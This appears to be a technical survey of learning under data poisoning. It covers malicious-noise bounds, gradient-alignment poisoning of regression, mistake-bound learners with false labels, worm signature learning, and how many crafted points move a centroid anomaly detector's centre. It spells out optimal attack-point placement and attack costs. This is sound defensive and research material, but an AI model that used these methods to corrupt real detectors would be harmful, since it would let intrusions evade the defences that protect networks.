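When labels are noisy, every learner is unreliable on some inputs. Suppose that at a certain acidity a plant sometimes survives and sometimes dies. As the true survival rate rises from 0 to 1, a deterministic learner's prediction goes from "dies" to "survives", so at some rate in between, both predictions are about equally likely. At that rate, an adversary can use the concentration argument to force either prediction with on the order of √n changes. The adversary sees whether the test plant survived and forces the opposite prediction. The learner is then almost always wrong, while a random guess would be right about half the time. Hanneke and colleagues used this argument to show that deterministic learners cannot come close to the best rule in the class when labels are noisy.

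They left open whether randomized learners could. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) showed in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that they can. In the plant example, the learner can take a majority vote of about 1/η randomly chosen readings. On average, only one of these is corrupted. One reading changes the result only if the vote is almost tied, which happens with probability on the order of √η. At η = 0.01%, the learner would use 10,000 readings and lose on the order of 1% in accuracy.

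For a class of VC dimension d, Chornomaz and colleagues proved that the lowest excess error, meaning error beyond that of the best rule in the class, is on the order of √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. Their learner picks a rule at random, with probabilities that fall exponentially as a rule's disagreements with the data increase, so a few corrupted examples shift the probabilities only slightly. They also showed how to convert the learner so that the guarantee holds even if the adversary knows its random choices in advance.

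The best known general bounds are dη for clean labels and √(dη) for noisy ones. When dη is 0.0001, the second is a hundred times larger than the first. The constants are again large. The explicit upper bound for noisy labels is 36√(dη) ln(e/(dη)), which falls below 10% only when dη is less than about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

### More parameters, more room for poison

The factor d suggests that richer models are easier to poison. In *The poison of dimensionality*, Hoang (2024) found a related effect in linear and logistic regression for an attacker who only adds points but wants to dictate the whole model. Such an attacker can also cause any particular mistake the model is capable of.

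During training, each example pulls the model's parameters in some direction, called its gradient, and training stops when the pulls cancel out. Without a defence, an attacker who can give one poisoned point any values can make training stop at a chosen model, by picking a point whose pull exactly offsets the combined pull of the honest data at that model. *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one point can also be enough to plant a backdoor in linear models and two-layer neural networks. A standard defence limits the length of every gradient, so that no example pulls harder than a fixed amount.

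Hoang proved that this fails when the model has many parameters. In a space of D dimensions, an honest example usually points almost at right angles to the direction in which the model should move. Most of the honest pulls therefore cancel each other, and on average each contributes at most about 12/√D of its permitted strength. The attacker can line up the poisoned points so that each one pulls at full strength. With H honest and P poisoned points, and a small allowance for chance, the attacker can make training stop at any chosen model if P ≥ 13H/√D, or equivalently

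D ≥ 169H²/P².

At D = 1,024, the smallest size the theorem covers, the attacker needs about 41 poisoned points for every 100 honest ones, but at 1.69 million parameters, one per 100 is enough. The same condition applies to another common defence, which replaces the average gradient with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. Against this defence, the attacker can easily poison linear regression by generating inputs that look like honest ones and labelling them with the model they want the system to learn.

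The theorem assumes that the honest inputs are spread evenly in all directions, which real data seldom are. It also requires at least 6,272 D ln D honest examples, or about 150 billion for a model with 1.69 million parameters. The proof covers only these two defences, though Hoang expects the underlying effect to be more general. An attacker who can change only the labels, not the inputs, loses the √D advantage.

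Hoang proposes training on fewer features, which leaves the attacker fewer directions to exploit. In experiments on synthetic data and on images of digits and clothing, using fewer features made models more robust to poisoning, but removing too many left them unable to fit the honest data.

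## Counting mistakes when examples arrive one at a time

The guarantees so far assume that the honest examples are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. A detector that keeps learning doesn't receive such examples, because its traffic changes from hour to hour and an attacker chooses what to send and when. The mistake-bound model drops this assumption and measures a learner by the most wrong predictions it can make on any sequence of examples, including one that an adversary picks and orders.

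### Predicting first, learning afterwards

Littlestone (1988) describes the model as a series of trials in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*. In each trial the learner receives an example without its label, predicts the label, and then learns whether it was right. Some rule in the concept class labels every example correctly. A mistake bound is a limit on the learner's wrong predictions that holds for every rule in the class and every sequence of examples.

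With unlimited computing power, a learner can keep a list of all the rules that agree with the labels so far and follow their majority vote. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the list, so this "halving algorithm" makes at most log₂|C| mistakes on a class of |C| rules. For conjunctions over 30 attributes, that is at most 47 mistakes on a stream of any length.

The bound limits the number of mistakes but not their timing. Littlestone points out that an adversary could repeat one familiar example for as long as it likes before showing the learner something new. A detector with a bound of 47 might make no mistakes for a year and then several in a day.

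The model also requires someone to supply the right answer after each prediction. That suits a system whose operators investigate what it flags and what it misses, but not the centroid detector, which trains on whatever it has accepted.

### The smallest box under false labels

A single false label can make the halving algorithm permanently eliminate the true rule. In *On-Line Learning with Malicious Noise and the Closure Algorithm* (1994; journal version 1998), Auer and Cesa-Bianchi looked for a learner whose performance degrades gradually instead.

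The starting point is the closure algorithm, which generalizes the smallest-interval learner. It works for classes that are intersection-closed, meaning that the overlap of any two rules is also a rule in the class. Boxes with sides parallel to the axes and conjunctions both have this property. The closure of a set of examples is the overlap of all the rules in the class that contain them, and the algorithm predicts "positive" only inside the closure of the positive examples it has seen. For boxes, this is the smallest box around those examples.

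Suppose the plant from the earlier examples needs both the right acidity and the right moisture, and each is recorded on a scale with 100 steps. With honest labels, the learner errs only when a plant survives outside its current box. Each such mistake after the first pushes at least one side outwards by at least one step. There are 99 steps to gain in each direction, so the algorithm makes at most 1 + 2 × 99 = 199 mistakes. (The halving algorithm would make at most 24, but it would have to keep track of about 25 million boxes. If the scales were continuous, no finite bound would hold, since the box could grow by ever smaller amounts.)

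Now suppose the true range is pH 5 to 7 and moisture 20 to 40, and the learner has four correct positive readings at (5, 30), (7, 25), (6, 20) and (6, 40). One false "survived" label at (12, 90) permanently stretches the box, as it did with the smallest interval. The learner then misclassifies every later reading of a dead plant in the added region, and there is no limit to how many can arrive.

### What one false label costs

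Auer and Cesa-Bianchi extended the algorithm so that it makes at most

m + (d + 1)K

mistakes, where m is the closure algorithm's bound on honest data, K is the number of corrupted labels and d is a combinatorial measure of the class's complexity. The VC dimension can serve as d, and a simple repair is enough to reach the bound.

The repaired learner stores each positive example on which it makes a mistake and predicts with the closure of the stored examples. When a negative example falls inside that closure, the learner finds a small group of stored examples whose closure contains it and deletes the group, without storing the negative example.

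In the case above, a correct "died" reading at (9, 60) falls inside the inflated box. The smallest box around the readings (5, 30) and (12, 90) contains this point, so the learner deletes both readings. The remaining three readings give a box from pH 6 to 7 and moisture 20 to 40. The deletion removes the false reading but also a correct one, so the learner may have to make another mistake to regain the part of the box it lost.

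The proof of the bound groups each mistake on a negative example with the earlier mistakes on positive examples that the learner deleted because of it. At least one label in each group must be false. If the deleted examples are all truly positive, the true rule contains their closure, which includes the negative example, so the negative label is false. No example belongs to two groups, so there are at most as many groups as false labels.

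The size of a group depends on how many stored examples the learner has to delete. In *A New PAC Bound for Intersection-Closed Concept Classes*, Auer and Ortner prove that any finite set of points inside some rule has a subset of at most d points with the same closure, where d is the VC dimension. For boxes in the plane, d is 4, since one point for each side is enough. A group therefore accounts for at most d + 1 mistakes.

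The remaining mistakes are on the positive examples still in storage. Each honest one lay outside the closure of those stored before it, so the ordinary closure algorithm would also have erred on it, and there can be at most m of these. Each false one adds one mistake and accounts for one false label that belongs to no group. The total is therefore at most m + (d + 1)K mistakes.

With 10 false labels, the bound for the plant is 199 + 5 × 10 = 249 mistakes. The bound is lower for a learner that picks its deletions carefully. In the plane, two stored points are always enough to span a box around the offending reading, as in the example, so each false label adds at most three mistakes and the bound falls to 229. In k ≥ 2 dimensions, k points are enough.

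These bounds depend on the number of false labels, not their share of the data. Ten false labels cause the learner to make at most 30 extra mistakes, whether the stream has a thousand readings or a billion.

### When false labels keep coming

An attacker who never stops corrupting labels can cause mistakes forever, so for this case a rate is more informative. Suppose that at most a fraction r of the learner's mistakes come from false labels. (False labels that match the learner's prediction don't change its box.) The number of mistakes M is then at most m + 3rM for boxes in the plane, which gives

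M ≤ m/(1 − 3r).

The plant learner makes at most 284 mistakes at r = 10% and at most 1,990 at r = 30%. The bound disappears when r reaches one third.

No learner that always predicts with a box can tolerate that rate. Suppose the readings (5, 20) and (7, 40) are labeled "survived" and (6, 30) is labeled "died". Every box contradicts at least one of these labels, and the adversary keeps presenting a reading whose label the learner's current box contradicts. After 300 mistakes, at least one of the three readings has appeared no more than 100 times. Some box fits the other two, so the false labels could all be on that reading, and they would make up no more than a third of the mistakes. The adversary can continue this forever. Auer and Cesa-Bianchi also report that for several classes their algorithm is efficient and tolerates noise up to the information-theoretic limit.

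*Learning nested differences in the presence of malicious noise* (Auer, 1997) extended the approach to more complicated rules, such as a box with a smaller box cut out of it and an even smaller one put back. The noise rate that its PAC algorithm tolerates depends on the VC dimension of the plain boxes, and adding more layers doesn't lower it.

### From mistakes back to PAC learning

Auer and Cesa-Bianchi also showed how to efficiently convert any algorithm for noisy on-line learning into a PAC learner that tolerates malicious noise. This works because a mistake bound holds even when an adversary chooses the examples. If the adversary replaces a whole example, the on-line learner receives at most one more false label.

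A simple version runs the on-line algorithm once through a random sample. Suppose the plant learner reads 10,000 draws with 1% malicious noise, so about 100 are false. It makes at most about 199 + 2 × 100 = 399 mistakes on honest draws, since each group of three contains at least one false label. Its average error over the 9,900 honest draws is therefore at most about 4%. At least one of the boxes the learner used must be as good as this average, and a test on fresh draws can find one that is nearly as good.

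As the sample grows, the 199 matters less and the average error approaches 2η/(1 − η), or about 2% here. For a general class this becomes dη/(1 − η), so the method can reach an error below ε if

η < ε/(d + ε).

At ε = 0.1, the limit for boxes in the plane (d = 2) is 4.8%, compared with the general ceiling of 9.1%. The limit falls as the number of dimensions grows, reaching about 0.5% in 20 dimensions, while the ceiling stays the same.

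### Labels that come from the learner itself

A system that retrains on its own output faces another kind of false label. Dmitriev, Franck and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in an Echo Chamber*, study a learner whose adversary may give either the true label or the label that one of the learner's earlier rules would have given. The learner isn't told which it received. Only wrong predictions on rounds with a true label count as mistakes.

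A closure-type learner can tolerate any number of replayed labels. For example, the true rule might be positive from some unknown value upwards on a scale from 1 to 100. The learner starts by predicting "negative" everywhere and extends its positive region only when it receives a positive label outside it. All its earlier regions were smaller, so none of them could have produced that label, and the label must be true. The learner makes at most 100 mistakes.

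With correct labels, the halving algorithm would make no more than six mistakes. But its successive rules can change a point's label in either direction, and once two earlier rules have disagreed about a point whose true label is still unknown, either label could be a replay. The adversary can then keep presenting that point indefinitely. Dmitriev and colleagues prove that when the adversary chooses the points, no learner can improve on the slow learner by more than a constant factor. When the points are drawn at random, the expected number of mistakes grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. They also show that a learner restricted to rules from the class can succeed only if the class is intersection-closed, or very nearly so.

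### Learning a worm's signature from correct labels

An adversary can cause many mistakes without corrupting any labels. In *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) apply the mistake-bound model to programs that learn to recognize a computer worm from samples of its traffic. Such a program outputs a signature, typically a set of short byte patterns, or tokens, that must all be present. Earlier work had demonstrated attacks on particular programs, but Venkataraman and colleagues prove limits for every program that relies on similar properties of the traffic.

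In their model, the true signature consists of n critical tokens. The attacker hides each one among other tokens that the learner can't distinguish from it, and the real token and its lookalikes form a "reflecting set" of size r. The learner therefore starts with rⁿ possible signatures. It sees one sample at a time, predicts whether the sample is malicious, and always receives the correct label. It may use any kind of rule, not only conjunctions.

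Venkataraman and colleagues show that the attacker can force any deterministic learner to make at least

n log₂ r

mistakes. Littlestone's adversary argument explains the number. The attacker presents a sample with every token from all the reflecting sets but one, and half of the tokens from that one. The sample is malicious exactly if the real token is in the half that was included. Nothing the learner has seen favours either half, so whatever it predicts, a signature remains for which it is wrong. The attacker can repeat this log₂ r times for each of the n sets. Against a learner that tosses coins, the bound is half as large on average.

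With n = 10 critical tokens and reflecting sets of size r = 1,024, the attacker can force 100 mistakes, or an average of 50 against a randomized learner. That is few compared with the 2¹⁰⁰ possible signatures. Littlestone's Winnow algorithm comes close to this limit. Its mistakes grow only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant attributes, and its bound is n(log r + log n), or about 133 here, ignoring constant factors. Whether 100 mistakes are tolerable depends on how much damage each undetected copy of the worm does.

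Defenders often care more about one kind of mistake than the other, which helps the attacker a great deal. If the learner must make fewer than t false positives, where t is less than n, the attacker can force at least (n − t)(r − 1) missed attacks. If the learner is allowed no false positives, the attacker can make it miss n(r − 1) malicious samples, or 10,230 in the example. The standard learner for conjunctions, which is the closure algorithm for that class, meets this limit exactly, because each missed attack lets it drop at least one of the 10,230 tokens that don't belong.

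Limiting missed attacks leads to far more mistakes. If the learner must miss fewer than t attacks, the attacker can force at least r^(n/(t+1)) − 1 false alarms, or about a million for t = 4. If the learner may miss none, it has to flag anything that matches any remaining candidate. Each harmless sample then rules out only one candidate, so the false alarms total about 10³⁰. A malicious sample is much more informative because it lets the learner eliminate every token missing from it at once.

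### When the attacker can't force the mistakes

All these bounds require the attacker to find convincing lookalikes for the critical tokens. Venkataraman and colleagues argue that an attacker can probably do this whenever a program relies on traffic statistics, since many harmless patterns are also rare. Without lookalikes, r is 1 and the bound is zero.

In the halving argument, the attacker also needs harmless samples that contain every critical token but one. If real traffic never contains such samples, a signature can be useful without classifying them correctly. Venkataraman and colleagues' overlap ratio is the largest share of the signature's tokens that appear together in normal traffic. For learners that use linear separators, the lower bound at overlap ratio q falls to log r/log(1/q). With r = 1,024, the bound is about 66 mistakes at q = 0.9, 10 at q = 0.5 and 3 at q = 0.1. A smaller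 lower bound doesn't prove that any particular learner will do well, and Venkataraman and colleagues claim only that learned signatures may work for worms with a low overlap ratio.

Correct labels also matter. Venkataraman and colleagues assume that monitoring on the protected machines confirms which samples are really attacks. If false labels get through, the bound for the repaired closure algorithm allows up to 10,241 mistakes for each one, because conjunctions over 10,240 tokens have a VC dimension of 10,240.

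Finally, the true signature has to stay fixed. The learner eventually stops making mistakes only because each mistake permanently rules out some candidates. An attacker can make the learner start again by switching to an exploit with a different signature.

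## How many points it takes to move a detector's centre

The centroid detector gets no feedback on its errors, so an attacker's points go unchallenged once it accepts them. The attacker's effort depends mainly on how many points it takes to move the mean to the target.

*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) traces the question to an email virus detector that Nelson and colleagues had built at Berkeley. The detector classified about 99% of messages correctly in tests, but they had not considered that an attacker might contaminate its training data. That oversight led to Nelson's 2005 master's thesis, which analysed the centroid detector because it was simpler than the virus detector. Nelson and Anthony Joseph published a paper on the problem in 2006. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) credits these two works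 with the first analysis of the attack.

The analysis favours the attacker by assuming that, once the attack begins, the attacker supplies every new point and nobody reacts to false alarms. Limits on the attacker's share of the traffic or on false alarms make the attack much harder. The radius r stays fixed, which is realistic because operators usually set it by hand after looking at the alarms. If the detector also learned its radius from the data, the attacker could poison that too.

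### The best place for an attack point

Let c₀ be the detector's centre before the attack, cᵢ its centre after i attack points, and a an arrow of length one pointing from c₀ towards the target. The relative displacement is

D = (cᵢ − c₀)·a / r.

The product with a gives the part of the movement that is towards the target, and dividing by r expresses it in radii. A target D radii outside the boundary becomes acceptable once the centre has moved D radii straight towards it. For example, the detector with centre (3, 2) and radius 2.5 rejected the point (7, 5), which is 5 units, or two radii, from the centre. The point is therefore one radius outside the boundary, so the attacker needs D = 1.

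Suppose the attacker sends a point x = c + b, where c is the current centre and b is the arrow from there to the new point. The detector ignores the point if b is longer than r. Otherwise it trains on it. If its mean now covers m points, including the new one, the centre moves by b/m and D grows by

(b·a)/(rm).

The arrow of length at most r that makes b·a largest has length exactly r and points straight at the target. The best attack point therefore lies where the line from the centre to the target crosses the boundary, and it adds 1/m to D. A boundary point 30 degrees off that line adds 87% as much, and a point on the line halfway to the boundary adds 50% as much.

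If the detector retrains after every point and never discards one, the size of later steps depends on how many points it holds, not on where they lie. Taking a smaller step now therefore can't make later steps larger, so the best plan for the whole attack is to maximize each step, as Kloft and Laskov point out.

If the detector uses a kernel, the ideal attack point may not correspond to any real input. The bounds still apply because they limit the best conceivable attack, and Kloft and Laskov expect a real attacker to come close enough with moderate extra effort.

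### A detector that forgets nothing

Suppose the detector holds n points when the attack begins and keeps everything it accepts. The first attack point makes its mean an average of n + 1 points, the second an average of n + 2, and so on. After i perfectly placed points, the displacement is

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i).

The small detector in the example has n = 3. The first attack point is (5, 3.5), which moves the centre from (3, 2) to (3.5, 2.375), a quarter of a radius. The second moves it a fifth of a radius and the third a sixth. After six points D is 0.996, and after the seventh the detector accepts (7, 5).

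A logarithm gives a simple upper bound on this sum. Each term 1/(n + k) is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n + k − 1 and n + k, because the curve stays above that value until the end of the stretch. Adding the areas gives

D ≤ ln(n + i) − ln n = ln(1 + i/n).

Solving for i gives the number of points the attacker needs:

i ≥ n(e^D − 1).

With n = 1,000, moving the centre by one radius takes at least 1,718 points, moving it by two takes at least 6,389, and moving it by three takes at least 19,086. The bound is nearly exact, since an attacker who places every point perfectly needs 1,720 points to move the centre by one radius.

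The number of attack points needed grows exponentially with the distance the centre has to move, because each attack point becomes part of the mean and makes it harder for later points to shift. Each further radius requires the detector's total number of points to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

The bound also implies that, to move the centre by D radii, attack points must make up at least 1 − e^(−D) of all the points the detector holds at the end. This fraction does not depend on n, although the required number of attack points is proportional to n. It is 63% for one radius and 95% for three, far above the malicious noise limit of ε/(1 + ε) for any useful ε. The fraction is this high because the detector rejects points outside its sphere, which limits how far any one accepted point can move the centre.

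### Attacking in a few rounds

If a detector retrains only at intervals, such as once a night, the attacker can place many points at the same spot on the boundary before the sphere moves. Barreno and colleagues calculated how to divide the points among T rounds of retraining, for a detector that starts with a centre but no training data to hold it in place.

Sending every point in one round is a poor plan for the attacker. The mean cannot move past the points the attacker adds, so the centre moves by at most one radius per round, however many there are. Sending too many early also makes the centre harder to move later.

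Let Mᵢ be the total number of points after round i. The new points in that round make up a fraction 1 − Mᵢ₋₁/Mᵢ of the total and all lie one radius ahead of the centre, so the centre moves by that fraction of a radius. In the first round there are no old points, so it moves by a full radius. The total displacement is

D = T − (M₁/M₂ + M₂/M₃ + … + M_{T−1}/M_T).

The attacker wants the sum in brackets to be as small as possible. If the first round uses one point and the whole attack uses M, the ratios in the sum multiply to 1/M, whatever happens in between. Numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so the total should grow by the same factor in every round. Each ratio is then M^(−1/(T−1)). Substituting this into the formula and solving for M gives

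M ≥ ((T − 1)/(T − D))^(T−1).

For D = 3 and T = 4, the bound is 3³ = 27 points. The attacker sends 1, 2, 6 and 18 points in the four rounds, for running totals of 1, 3, 9 and 27. The centre moves by one radius in the first round and by two thirds of a radius in each of the others. With T = 10, the bound is (9/7)⁹, or about 9.6 points.

More rounds make the attack cheaper, but only up to a point. The formula is the same as

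M ≥ (1 − (D − 1)/(T − 1))^(−(T−1)),

which approaches e^(D−1) as T grows. The exponent is D − 1 because the first radius costs only one point and the rest of the journey costs an exponential number. For D = 3 the limit is e², or about 7.4. That is slightly optimistic for the attacker, who can't send fractions of a point. One point per round gives a displacement of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which first exceeds 3 at the eleventh point.

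This bound guarantees nothing for targets within one radius of the boundary, since an attacker can reach them with a single point. Barreno and colleagues acknowledged that this range was important, because an attacker's target may well lie close to the boundary. They addressed this by giving the detector n initial points, which again gives n(e^D − 1) if the number of rounds is unlimited.

With n initial points and only T rounds, the same reasoning about equal ratios leads to the bound that Nelson gives:

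M ≥ n(1 − D/T)^(−T) − n.

For D = 3, the two versions require the following numbers of attack points.

| Rounds of retraining | No initial data | 1,000 initial points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27 | 255,000 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 34,401 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 20,029 |
| No limit | 7.4 | 19,086 |

With 1,000 initial points and four rounds, the attacker has to quadruple the detector's data each round, to 4,000, 16,000, 64,000 and then 256,000 points. Infrequent retraining is therefore an obstacle to reaching distant targets, but it matters much less for near ones. At D = 0.179, an attacker can reach the target in a single round with about 218 points, compared with 196 if the detector retrains after every point.

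Nelson found that dividing the points among the rounds is equivalent to a puzzle about stacking blocks to reach as far as possible over the edge of a table. In the best stack, the centre of mass of the upper blocks sits directly above the edge of the block beneath them. The middle of that block is half a block's length from their centre of mass, just as each batch of attack points lies one radius from the current mean. The heavier the upper blocks are, the less the next block shifts the combined centre of mass. The detector's initial data correspond to an extra weight on the outer edge of the top block.

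### The cost of never forgetting

Nelson called the exponential bound a positive result but also saw that it comes at the expense of adapting to honest change.

Suppose the average of normal traffic permanently moves by half a radius and the detector accepts all the new traffic. A detector that has accumulated a million points needs another million to move its centre halfway to the new average. Kloft and Laskov objected that such slow adaptation defeats the purpose of a detector that learns continuously, and they analysed detectors that hold only a fixed number of points.

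### A sliding window

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, showed that a window of fixed size replaces the exponential bound with a linear one. The simplest version of such a detector stores no individual points. It keeps only the mean, and when it accepts a point x it moves the mean to

c + (x − c)/n,

as if it had removed a point lying exactly at the centre to make room for x. Each update multiplies the weight of all earlier data by 1 − 1/n, so old points gradually fade out.

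The best attack point still lies on the boundary in the direction of the target, and it adds 1/n to D. But the detector now always divides by n, however many attack points it has already accepted, so the last one moves the centre as far as the first did. After i points,

D = i/n,

and the attacker needs only nD points. The three-point detector from the example, with this rule, accepts (7, 5) after three attack points instead of seven.

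Another detector might store its n points and discard one at random for each new one. The discarded point lies, on average, at the mean of the stored points, so the average step is again (x − c)/n and the expected displacement is i/n. The actual displacement in any single attack depends on which points are discarded. The centre moves further than average if the discarded point was on the far side of the centre from the target, and less far if it was on the near side.

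Discarding the oldest point is less safe than the other two rules. The oldest points are honest and lie, on average, at the original centre. Replacing one with a point a full radius ahead of the current centre therefore moves the centre by (1 + D)/n on average, so the attack speeds up as the displacement D grows. With n = 1,000, moving the centre by one radius takes about 694 points instead of 1,000. Kloft and Laskov argued in a 2010 technical report that this rule is no safer than the others, because the attacker cannot influence which point leaves but knows it in advance.

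The acceleration stops once the window contains only attack points. Their positions then range from about one radius behind the centre to one radius ahead of it. Each swap replaces the rearmost point with a new one at the front, which moves the centre by about 2/n of a radius, twice as far as under the rule that removes the mean. Moving the centre three radii takes about 1,670 points in total.

The same quick turnover helps the detector follow legitimate changes in normal traffic. If the detector accepts all the new traffic and keeps a window of 1,000 points, its centre moves halfway to the new position after 500 new points when it discards the oldest points, and after 693 when it removes the mean instead.

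### Targets near the boundary

Exponential and linear growth differ greatly only for distant targets. With n = 1,000, the attacker needs the following numbers of points.

| Displacement D | Detector forgets nothing | Detector drops the mean or a random point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.058 | 60 | 58 |
| 0.179 | 196 | 179 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |

The figures in the last column are averages if the detector drops a random point.

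The first two rows come from Kloft and Laskov, who measured how far 20 known exploits lay outside the boundary of a detector trained on 1,000 ordinary web requests. The nearest was 0.058 radii away and the farthest was 0.179. Even for the farthest, the attacker needs only 17 more points against a detector that keeps every point than against one with a window of 1,000.

For small D, e^D − 1 is approximately D + D²/2, so never forgetting multiplies the number of points an attacker needs by only about 1 + D/2. At D = 0.179 the attacker needs just under 10% more points, while at D = 3 the attacker needs more than six times as many. If these exploits are typical, the exponential guarantee mostly protects against attacks that an intruder does not need to make.

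For nearby targets, the detector's protection comes from the number of points it averages. If it has accumulated a million points, an attacker must send about 196,000 to achieve D = 0.179. If it uses a window instead, the attacker must send 17.9% of the window's size, or 179,000 points for a window of a million. Unlike the accumulating detector, a detector with a fixed window does not become ever slower to adapt. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise. Enlarging the window from 1,000 to 100,000 points raises the number the attacker needs from 179 to 17,900, but the detector also takes 100 times as many points to follow a legitimate change in the data.

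Barreno and colleagues note that a smaller radius also makes the detector more robust, because the attacker's progress is measured in radii. If the operator cut the radius by 10%, the farthest exploit's distance from the centre would rise from 1.179 radii to 1.31. D would rise from 0.179 to 0.31, and with a window of 1,000 the attacker would need 310 points instead of 179. However, a smaller sphere rejects more legitimate traffic.

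### Discarding the nearest point

The detector could instead discard the stored point closest to each new one, which seems to offer more protection without a larger window. In a crowded sphere, the two points would lie almost in the same place, so the swap would hardly move the mean. An attacker who kept sending points to the same spot would mostly replace their own earlier ones.

The attacker can get round this by choosing which stored point to replace. Each stored point has a Voronoi cell, the region closer to it than to any other stored point, and a new point replaces the stored point whose cell it lands in. For each cell, the attacker finds the accepted location farthest in the direction of the target and calculates how far the swap would move the centre that way. They then send the point that would move it farthest. This takes up to n small optimization problems per attack point, which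 standard software solves efficiently.

As the sphere moves, a cell can end up entirely outside it. The detector then rejects every new point in that cell, so the point stored there stays in the window permanently and holds the mean back. Kloft and Laskov's attack avoids this by replacing such a point just before its cell leaves the sphere, even if replacing a different point would move the mean further at that step.

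Kloft and Laskov could work out the best single step against this rule but not the best sequence of steps, so they measured the attack's progress by simulation. They drew 100 points from a Gaussian distribution, set the radius to give an expected false alarm rate of 0.1%, and sent 500 attack points in a randomly chosen direction. They repeated this in between 2 and 100 dimensions and averaged the results over ten runs.

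The displacement grew linearly with the number of attack points in every case, but it grew faster in high dimensions. In low dimensions, the detector did about as well as one that discards no points, whose centre can move at most ln 6, or 1.8, radii after 500 attack points. In high dimensions, it did worse than the detector that removes its mean, whose centre moves five radii.

Kloft and Laskov explain the effect of dimension with a rough calculation. Suppose the n cells were equal balls of radius ρ that together filled the sphere. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball is proportional to the dth power of its radius, so nρ^d = r^d, and therefore

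ρ = r/n^(1/d).

A swap moves one of the n stored points by about ρ, which adds about 1/n^(1/d) × 1/n to D. The factor 1/n^(1/d) is the attack's speed relative to its speed against the rule that removes the mean. For n = 100, it is 10% in two dimensions, 56% in eight and about 95% in 100. The factor rises with dimension because 100 points that crowd the sphere in two dimensions are sparse in 100, where even a new point's nearest neighbour is far away.

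The calculation is only a guide, because balls cannot completely fill a sphere and because the factor never exceeds one, while the simulated attack was sometimes faster than that. A swap can gain more than a full radius when the discarded point lies behind the centre. This also happens when a detector discards its oldest points.

Adding dimensions stops helping the attacker once there are more dimensions than stored points. Kloft and Laskov proved that there is always a best attack point in the space spanned by the n stored points and the direction of the target. This space has at most n + 1 dimensions.

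### A test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested the attack on real web requests. They used the rule that discards the nearest point because they considered the other rules trivial to attack. They recorded ten days of traffic at a Fraunhofer research institute and randomly selected 2,950 of the 145,069 requests as normal data. For intrusions, they used 69 examples of 20 exploits from Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit.

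The detector described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. Without poisoning, it detected an average of 98.7% of the intrusions in its test data over false alarm rates of up to 1%.

There are 256³, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences of three bytes, but the requests varied in far fewer directions. In samples of 1,000 requests, 250 directions accounted for 99% of the variation. That is still many dimensions for a window of a few hundred points, so Kloft and Laskov expected the attack to progress almost as fast as i/n.

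The researchers filled a window with 250 normal requests and set the radius to give a 0.1% false alarm rate on them. For each exploit, they picked one example at random and poisoned the detector until it accepted that example. In the final version of the study, from 2012, the attacks succeeded after overwriting between 2% and 35% of the window, or about 5 to 88 requests.

The displacement again grew roughly linearly, but at about half the expected rate. Kloft and Laskov attribute this to the approximations they had to make when turning ideal attack points into real requests. The slower growth may therefore reflect the limits of their attack more than any strength of the rule, and a more skilful attacker might need fewer requests.

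The experiment shows that poisoning is practical against a small window, but it gives little evidence about whether forgetting made the detector easier to poison. When i is 35% of n, the linear formula gives a displacement of 0.35 radii and the logarithmic bound gives 0.30, so the two predictions are still close. The measured displacements were smaller than either. Distinguishing linear from logarithmic growth would require targets much farther from the boundary than any of these 20 exploits.

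## What changes when the attacker supplies only part of the traffic

The linear and exponential bounds both assume that every new point comes from the attacker once an attack begins. On a working network, honest traffic also keeps arriving and pulls the centre back. Kloft and Laskov proved that if the attacker supplies a fixed share ν of the points, the centre's expected displacement is at most ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long the attack lasts.

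### Where the centre stops

In Kloft and Laskov's model, each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν and is honest otherwise. The honest points are independent draws from a fixed distribution whose mean is the detector's original centre. The detector has a window of size n and removes the current mean c when it adds a point x, so the centre moves by (x − c)/n. Kloft and Laskov initially assume that the detector accepts every honest point, even one outside its sphere.

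Suppose the centre has already moved D radii towards the target. The best attack point still lies on the boundary, straight ahead, and adds 1/n to D. An honest point lies on average at the original centre, D radii behind, so it subtracts D/n on average. Weighting the two by their probabilities gives an expected change of

ν/n − (1 − ν)D/n.

The attacker's push stays the same throughout, while the honest pull grows with D. They cancel when ν = (1 − ν)D, or

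D = ν/(1 − ν).

Each new point closes a fraction (1 − ν)/n of the remaining gap on average. After i points, counting honest ones and the attacker's together, the expected displacement is therefore

E(D) = (1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i) · ν/(1 − ν).

With ν = 0.05 and n = 1,000, this gives a displacement of the centre of about 0.032 after 1,000 points and 0.050 after 3,000, and it never exceeds 0.053. About 50 of the first 1,000 points come from the attacker. Without honest traffic in between, those 50 would have moved the centre by 0.05, and each further 50 would have moved it by another 0.05, without limit.

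Kloft and Laskov checked the formula by simulating the model in two dimensions, with ν = 0.05 and a window of 100,000. The displacement, averaged over ten runs, followed the predicted curve closely for 500,000 points.

They call the result a much stronger guarantee than the exponential bound for a detector that keeps every past point, but that bound applies when the attacker supplies all the traffic. If such a detector also receives honest points, the same two forces act on its centre, and the only difference is that the divisor grows. Its centre approaches the same limit more slowly, reaching about 0.025 after 1,000 points in the example instead of 0.032. The limit therefore comes from the honest traffic, and the window affects only how quickly the centre approaches it.

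### Averages and single attacks

The limit applies to the average over many attacks. In any single attack, the attacker's points may arrive in clusters, or a run of honest points may fall on the target's side. Kloft and Laskov therefore bound the variance of D as well. Their bound shrinks to zero as the window and the number of points grow, so with a large window nearly every long attack ends close to the average.

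The bound is much weaker for small windows. At ν = 0.05, after a long attack, it allows a standard deviation of about 0.002 radii for a window of 100,000 but 0.024 for a window of 1,000, which is almost half the limit. The bound is conservative because it allows for honest points lying a full radius out along the attack direction. If their variation were spread evenly over 250 directions, the standard deviation for the smaller window would be about 0.005.

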